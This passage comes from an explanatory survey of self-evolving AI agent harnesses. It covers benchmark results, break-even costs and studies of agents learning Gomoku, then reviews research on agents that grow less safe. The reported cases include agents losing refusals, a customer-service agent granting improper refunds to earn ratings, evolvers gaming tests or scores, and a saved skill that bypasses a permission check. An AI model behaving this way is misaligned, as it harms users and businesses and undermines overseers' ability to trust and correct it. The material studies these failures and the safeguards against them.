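In one experiment, the agents could not use the benchmark's unit tests. The solver's model chose one of the parallel attempts, and the other methods returned their final attempt. In a second experiment, the methods could use the test results, and the table counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The scores are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, over two runs each.

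| Method | Without unit tests (%) | With unit tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential attempts | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Task-specific evolution | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the starting harness. The loss came entirely from GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained one or two points. Small differences mean little here, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% with the starting harness in the first experiment and 56.9% with the same harness in the second. On this evidence, parallel attempts are the safer choice, since they helped all three models.

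With unit tests, a single attempt with the best evolved harness averaged 69.7%, two percentage points above the starting harness. Five attempts made while AHE edited the harness solved fewer tasks than five independent attempts with no edits. If the edits had greatly improved the agent, the later attempts should have solved enough additional tasks to put AHE ahead.

Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 did not clearly change the result. With unit tests and ten attempts, task-specific evolution solved 94.4% of tasks, sequential attempts 93.1%, parallel attempts 88.7% and harness evolution 86.5%. Wang and colleagues consider task-specific evolution's 1.3-point lead too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

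The edits were mostly sensible, but many recorded a fix for a single task. For instance, when the agent had trouble building a compiler, the evolver noted which version of a required program to install and that it had to be installed before the tests. This saved time on the next attempt at that task, but a capable agent could often have worked out such fixes again, and the hardest tasks remained unsolved.

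Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks to see whether any edits would carry over. The held-out average was 63.2% both before and after harness evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs of 34 tasks, one more success adds about 1.5 points, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

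The result also concerns only one method on one benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line is already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. Yang and colleagues' version of the same loop did improve held-out results in most programming languages. Huang and colleagues also used held-out tasks to score the best harnesses in Evo-Bench, which gained most where the starting harness lacked search tools.

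### Long games

Wang and colleagues then tried games with unfamiliar rules, frequent feedback and more room for improvement. They compared task-specific evolution with sequential attempts that used a fixed harness. Both started from well-developed harnesses.

On ARC-AGI-3, the visual puzzle games from the earlier comparison of editing permissions, task-specific evolution of the whole harness raised the score by about 80% with both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The score for a completed level is

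min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of a point, so efficiency has a large effect. The number of completed levels rose by a little under 40%, from 4.5 to 6.2 per game with Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 with Terra, out of an average of 7.3.

In five EdgeBench tasks, the agent writes a program that plays a game, such as exploring a dungeon or running a theme park. Each method had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an overall gain of about 11%. Task-specific evolution did better in seven of the ten combinations of game and model.

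These are good results for adapting a harness during one long task, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the finished harness would help with the next game.

### When a harness pays for itself

Using unit tests to select among several attempts gives extra attempts an advantage they often lack in practice. Someone with five answers to a real task has to choose one, usually without hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench, five parallel attempts gained 14.4 points when unit tests were used to select the answer, but only 4.1 when the model selected it.

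Extra attempts also cost money on every task, whereas a harness search is paid for once. A search with ten rounds of 89 tasks and two attempts at each task takes 1,780 runs. Making four extra attempts on each later task would take as many runs after 445 tasks (1,780 / 4). After that, the harness search is cheaper, if it brings the same gain as the extra attempts and if analysis and editing are free.

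A fuller version of the calculation is

N = (R + A) / (e − d)

where N is the number of later tasks, R is the number of runs in the search, and A is the cost of analysis and editing, measured in runs. The number of extra attempts per task is e, and d is the extra cost of one run with the new harness, as a share of an ordinary run.

| Assumption | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|
| Analysis is free and runs cost the same | 445 |
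| Analysis and editing add 7% to the search | about 476 |
| Each run with the new harness costs 20% more | about 468 |
| The search costs 67% to 80% less | 89 to 147 |

The 7% comes from Yang and colleagues, who spent $256 on analysis and editing and $3,667 on runs. The cheaper search assumes the saving that *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from testing each harness on a well-chosen subset of the tasks. The 20% is only an example.

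The assumption of equal gains matters more than any of these adjustments. If a harness does not improve performance on new tasks, as in Wang and colleagues' held-out test, it can save money only by making each run cheaper.

The cost of running a harness varies widely. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares two coding agents over 90 trials each. Claude Code solved 41 tasks and OpenCode 36, but Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task and OpenCode 1.36. The difference depends on how much fixed text the harness sends at every step, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. Optimization can reduce these costs. The optimized harness in *HarnessFlow* (2026) cost $0.23 per task on average, compared with $0.40 to $0.56 for harnesses built by people.

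In *SkillMOO*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many uses it takes for such savings to cover the cost of the search. They revised the skills for individual programming tasks, which cost $1.76 to $13.73 per task. Compared with the original skills, the savings covered this cost after 5 to 682 uses, with a median of 45. An agent with no skills was even cheaper, although it usually solved fewer tasks.

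If the log reader produces 20 reports a day, the 1,780-run search would use as many runs as four extra attempts at each report for about three weeks. The extra attempts would leave the operator with five versions of each report to choose from, and no answer key for that morning's latency figures to check them against.

### More reliable or able to do more

An edit can make an agent succeed more often on tasks it sometimes solves, or let it solve tasks it never could before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, to distinguish these effects.

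On a test of predicting criminal charges, an optimized harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's success by 25.1 points with one attempt per task, but by only 3 points with 64 attempts. Of the 53 tasks the model could already solve within 64 attempts, it still solved 49 with the new harness, and it solved seven new ones. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving tasks the model could already solve, which is valuable to anyone who can make only one attempt.

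Edits can also extend what an agent can do. GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of hard AppWorld tasks within 128 attempts using the starting harness, and 88.9% and 92.1% using two optimized harnesses.

### Rising scores in Gomoku

Ban and colleagues chose Gomoku to study what agents learn because a program can check whether a move is good. They let versions of Reflexion, Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine learn by playing three programmed opponents, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then tested the agents on 1,876 fixed positions and in games against the strongest opponent. They looked for five properties, in this order:

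1. The agent has stored an artifact and uses it when making decisions.
2. The artifact changes the agent's moves by more than chance would.
3. The new moves are better, and not merely legal.
4. No other part of the agent cancels the benefit.
5. Later versions keep the benefit and add to it.

They say that an ability has formed once the third and fourth properties both hold. They stopped at the first property that failed.

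| Property | Reflexion | Voyager | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact in use | yes | yes | yes |
| Moves change | yes | yes | yes |
| Moves improve | no | yes | yes |
| Benefit survives in play | not judged | no | yes |
| Later versions build on it | not judged | not judged | no |

#### Reflexion: fewer illegal moves

Reflexion's notes raised the share of good moves on the larger set of 1,756 positions from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. This share is the product of two others:

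P(good) = P(legal) × P(good given legal)

Without notes, 49.8% of the agent's moves were legal, and 16.0% of the legal moves were good. With the most successful notes, 83.5% were legal, and 12.3% of those were good. The agent had learned to stop playing on occupied points, but its legal moves were no better. Some of the newly legal moves may have come in harder positions, so Ban and colleagues checked two sets of notes using only positions where the agent had played legally both with and without them. In those positions, the agent lost slightly more good moves than it gained when it used the notes.

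Avoiding illegal moves is still a useful improvement. It just isn't evidence that the agent had learned better tactics.

#### Voyager: a useful skill that loses the game

Voyager's later skills found good moves in 459 positions where its earlier skills had not, and lost them in only 73. In all 20 games, it also built a row of four with both ends open, which normally wins, but it lost every game because its control script put blocking ahead of winning.

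Removing the skill that proposes attacking moves turned 20 losses into 20 wins. The skill led to positions where both players could win in one move, which the script handled badly. But the 20 lost games followed only four sequences of moves, so they provide less evidence than 20 different games would.

#### Darwin Gödel Machine: a score that rewards long games

The third version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent had the first four properties. It completed a row of five at all 19 opportunities and won 19 of 20 games. The next version on the main line won only nine games but scored higher, 357.8 against 347.0, because the scoring formula gives points for longer games and these made up for the lost wins. The last two versions did not win any games.

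The fixed positions were not a reliable guide to winning either, and a builder who used only them to choose a version would have picked the wrong one. The first edited version found a good move in 78.6% of the larger set but lost all 20 games, while the starting strategy found one in 48.7% and won all 20.

The study covers one game and one base model, so it can't tell how common these failures are.

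### Tracking improvement over time

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, measured how much agents improve for the money spent on learning. A model with fixed weights played chess, Go, Hex and NetHack, and revised its tools, skills and notes between rounds. At each checkpoint in the three board games, it also played held-out games that it could not learn from. *Plasticity* is the held-out gain divided by the cost of learning:

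(S_T − S₀) / C_T

where S₀ and S_T are the first and latest scores and C_T is the total cost so far. The headline figures use a fitted curve and stop when most of its rise is complete, so that money spent after progress stops does not count.

In the board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Claude Opus 5 gained 233 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest score. The ranking did not hold in NetHack, where Sol's score fell.

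Singh and colleagues found that, across 19 combinations of model and game, agents that used their stored artifacts more often tended to improve more. But in Go, the share of decisions in which Claude Opus 4.8 used an artifact with no identified mistake rose from about 60% to 93%, while its held-out score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%. They did not run a version in which the agent revised its artifacts without feedback, so they can't separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of extra computation.

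Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) added runs with the agent's artifact (its memory or skills) switched off in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, uses simulated trading tasks based on public market data. The agent learns from five tasks in a row, and the researchers test a frozen copy of the artifact before the first task and after each one. They compare the agent's results with those of an agent that never learns, and with its own results when the artifact is switched off. If switching it off makes no difference, the artifact probably did not cause the gain.

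SkillBoost, a method by the same researchers, beat the agent that never learned by 1.60 points on similar new tasks and by 0.54 on tasks with changed conditions. Turning off its skills lowered the held-out score by 1.24 points. SkillOpt gained 0.76 on similar tasks but lost 0.27 when conditions changed, and turning off its skill made almost no difference overall.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents forgot earlier lessons while learning unrelated ones. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of the sequences, compared with 23.6% for the agent that never learned. But when their scores fell, SkillOpt lost 5.6 points on average, while the other agent lost 3.1. Averaging over all sequences would understate the size of these losses.

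In the hardest test, a rule the agent had learned stopped being true, like the rule about the log format in the running example. After two tasks under the new rule, no method had adapted reliably better than the agent that never learned.

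## Running the loop on a live agent

A live agent works on tasks that nobody has graded, so its evolver has to infer success from indirect signs such as ratings, complaints and error messages. The tasks also change over time, so ratings may drop because of a new kind of user rather than the last edit. The trajectories contain private data, which an evolver may copy into an artifact used for all users. In the A-Evolve experiment, AWM's workflow file ended up containing login details for fictitious users, but a live agent's users would be real. A bad edit also affects every later user until someone notices it.

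### How experience can make an agent less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of its model calls).

In one memory test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies, and only 54.4% afterwards.

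A second test used 40 handwritten cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent's memory held past actions and the feedback they had received, and the agent then got a new request for which it might wrongly repeat what had worked before. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. On average, seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. Without the memory, they never did. The test shows that a misleading history can sway an agent, but not how often such histories arise, because the researchers wrote the memories.

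They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety score collapsed by round 60.

For the workflow test, a system called AFlow ran a 20-round search for a better way to solve programming problems. Its final workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

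Shao and colleagues tried to fix these problems by adding instructions, such as telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. The table shows percentages.

| Change to the agent | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
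| Misleading successes in memory | Unsafe actions | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Optimized workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The instructions helped in every case but never restored the original level of safety. Updating the model's weights also gradually made it less safe. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.8%.

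The tool tests gave the agent two similar tasks in a row. For example, the agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then be given an archive in the second that contains a file path leading outside the intended folder. Across 25 such pairs, eight models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks. The test does not measure how much reuse adds to the risk, because a model might write equally insecure code from scratch each time.

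Agents were even worse at rejecting other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. Qwen3-235B had the highest refusal rate, at 7.3% of the 371 samples. When instructed to refuse unsafe projects, it refused 69.0%.

### Harmless memories and harmful skills

Later work separates two routes to harm. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AWM and ReasoningBank to give agents memories from harmless tasks only. With AWM, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced ReasoningBank's memories with equally long general instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that each agent carried out.

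| Model | No memory | Harmless memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Nearly all of it describes how to complete a task, and none describes when to stop. Safety did not recover as the agents gained experience, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the damage but also made the agents refuse harmless ones.

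A harmful task can also leave behind a skill that does damage later. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save that setup as the team's standard. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends out their files too.

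The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session with only its skill library. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Harm occurred in 13.1% of the new tasks on average, compared with 1.5% when they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones.

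Usefulness and harm often rose together, so a gate that measures only task success could approve these skills. A safety check has to test the agent on harmful requests to catch the decline that Zhao and colleagues found, and on ordinary tasks to catch unsafe skills like these.

### Checking what the agent saves

Mao and colleagues also propose a remedy, SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them, but cannot add text. When retrieving skills for a later task, the system ranks them by usefulness and risk. It retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repair only if the repaired skill still works on harmless tasks. The table shows results in the new session for OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer, averaged over two skill-writing methods.

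| Protection | Tasks with harm (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, guided only by usefulness | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills, plug-ins and a separate monitor) | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve had the fewest harmful attempts, but its task completion rate was 12.7 points lower than the unprotected agent's. SecureClaw's fixed rules seem like the better trade-off. In 150 attempts each, SecureClaw completed 29 more tasks than SafeEvolve and had only one more harmful attempt. SafeEvolve's advantage is a cleaner skill library. Its agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw.

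Generated safety tools need checking too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which writes small programs that judge whether an agent's planned actions are safe. It merges each new program with similar old ones, and a separate agent audits the result before EVOLVE can reuse it. With two of the models tested, more than 20% of the programs had security flaws before the audit. On programming tasks with DeepSeek, the audit reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2%. A language model identified the flaws, so the figures don't show how many an attacker could exploit.

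EVOLVE detected unsafe behaviour better than four other systems on three benchmarks. But the step that merges new programs with old ones added little in the one test that isolated it. Removing the step lowered the F1 score, which balances missed dangers against false alarms, from 0.91 to 0.89.

### Higher scores without a better agent

An evolver can also raise the score in ways that don't help users. For example, one GEPA prompt listed the phrases that a Terminal-Bench test checks for. Held-out tasks catch many such cases. Live scores can be gamed too, as when an agent earns high ratings by giving refunds at the company's expense. If the log reader's score is the share of reports that finish without an error, an evolver could reach 100% by having the parser return zero whenever it can't find the latency field, which would put wrong figures in those reports.

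Live measurements are ambiguous even when the agent isn't taking a shortcut. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of a post by the software company Replit, notes that an agent may run for longer because it is doing more useful work or because it is stuck. Lower costs may mean it has become more efficient or has stopped doing something valuable. Someone has to read the agent's trajectories to find out which explanation is right.

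Telling the evolver not to cheat is a weak defence, because the evolver can misread or ignore the rule. *Self-Improving Harness Is an Experiment Design Problem* (2026), which megadragon91 posted on Hacker News, describes a practitioner's more than 1,000 harness experiments on Terminal-Bench tasks, starting with a file of explicit rules for the agent. As the title suggests, much of the builder's job is designing the experiment, including deciding what the evolver can read, change and measure.

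### Safeguards and their costs

Few studies have measured what safeguards cost in service, so the last column is mostly inferred from how each one works.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and logs that the evolver cannot write to | Edits that loosen a test or hide a failure | A person has to update the tests when the tasks change |
| Saved versions of every file | Losing a harness that worked | Restoring an old version also removes good edits made since |
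| A record of why each edit was made | Artifacts that nobody can judge later | Extra tokens, and evidence that may contain private data |
| Undoing single edits | Lasting damage from one bad edit | Someone has to find later edits that depend on it |
| Human review of risky edits | Harm that passes the automatic tests | Reviewers' time and slower repairs |
| Limits on what a generated tool can touch | Leaks and deleted data | Some legitimate tasks fail or wait for permission |
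| Fixed safety tests after each edit | A gradual loss of refusals | More runs, including some to detect needless refusals |

A-Evolve's evolver can edit its own tests, so a live system built this way would also need some tests that the evolver cannot change. In AHE, the evolver cannot change the scoring program.

The record of reasons matters because an agent can keep using a skill after the situation that justified it has passed. In an example from *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a coding agent finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a general repair skill. The agent reuses the skill in later tasks without seeing where it came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes the build-up of dangerous but useful tools as irreversible, because self-improvement rarely removes an ability. Saved versions make the build-up reversible in principle,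 but someone still has to recognise which tool is dangerous. Restoring files also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or issuing a refund.

A builder can save reviewers' time by sending them only edits that widen what the agent may do. A note about the new log format could go live after automatic tests, but a person would first have to review a parser written to use the network. The parser only has to read one folder and return figures, so denying it all other access would barely affect its work. This restriction would prevent the parser from leaking the logs, but it could still miscalculate the latency.

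### Replit: nightly repairs to a coding agent

Replit's agent builds whole applications from descriptions in ordinary language. The company described its improvement loop in a post that Plushcap (2026), an index of company blogs, dates to 23 June 2026. According to ZenML's summary, the loop draws on three kinds of evidence:

- ViBench is a benchmark based on anonymised requests from real users. The agent builds an application, and a second agent operates it to check that it works. Georgian's *Vibe Check*, by the firm that created ViBench with Replit, reports that Replit runs it about ten times a week.
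- A/B tests give the old version to some users and the new one to others at the same time, so a change in the mix of users affects both.
- Telescope, a system for analysing trajectories, summarises what went wrong in each session and groups similar failures.

An agent reads this evidence, proposes a cause, writes a fix, tests it and recommends whether to release it. In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent's working environment was not starting properly. The loop wrote a fix and a regression test, engineers approved the change the same day, and user sentiment then recovered.

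In ZenML's account, engineers choose which failures to pursue and approve every launch. In CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*, however, Replit's chief executive describes an agent that reads the day's trajectories each night and writes prompt changes that go into an A/B test. He adds, "That's autonomous now." Both accounts could be true if changes enter the test automatically and engineers decide only on the full release, but neither includes this detail.

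These descriptions of the process include no figures on how much the loop has improved the agent. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), which advertises a talk by Replit's president, promises "compounding overnight gains" but also gives no figures. Segner's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) describes another company's loop that learns from user feedback.

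A/B tests suit a company with many users. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a change of d in a success rate p takes about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

sessions with each version. If 60% of sessions succeed, detecting a two-point gain takes about 9,600 sessions per version. The log reader, with 20 reports a day, would need more than two and a half years. It could detect a 20-point gain in about ten days, provided that someone checks whether each report is right.

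### Hermes Agent: skills that change in the background

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* is a general-purpose agent that keeps memories and writes its own skills. About every ten turns, a background copy of the agent reviews the conversation and can create or revise skills. The *Curator* page of the product's documentation describes the controls in unusual detail.

A ledger records who made each edit, what changed and, where available, the session that prompted it. The user can undo one edit without affecting other skills. A separate maintenance process archives skills that have gone unused for a set time but never deletes them automatically. It saves a copy of the whole library before the optional step that merges skills.

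Some of these controls have gaps. If Hermes can't write the ledger entry, the edit still goes through. Pinning a skill prevents its deletion but not changes to its content. The background review can rewrite even skills the user wrote by hand. Users can require approval for these edits, but this setting is off by default. Hermes can also ask before running dangerous commands and work inside an isolated container.

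The documentation has no measurements of whether the skills help, but Mao and colleagues tested Hermes's built-in method. In the new session, the agent completed 64.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 13.3% without skill-writing. But during the earlier learning tasks, harm on harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 17.3%. They did not test human approval as a remedy, so it is not known how many of the unsafe skills a reviewer would have stopped.
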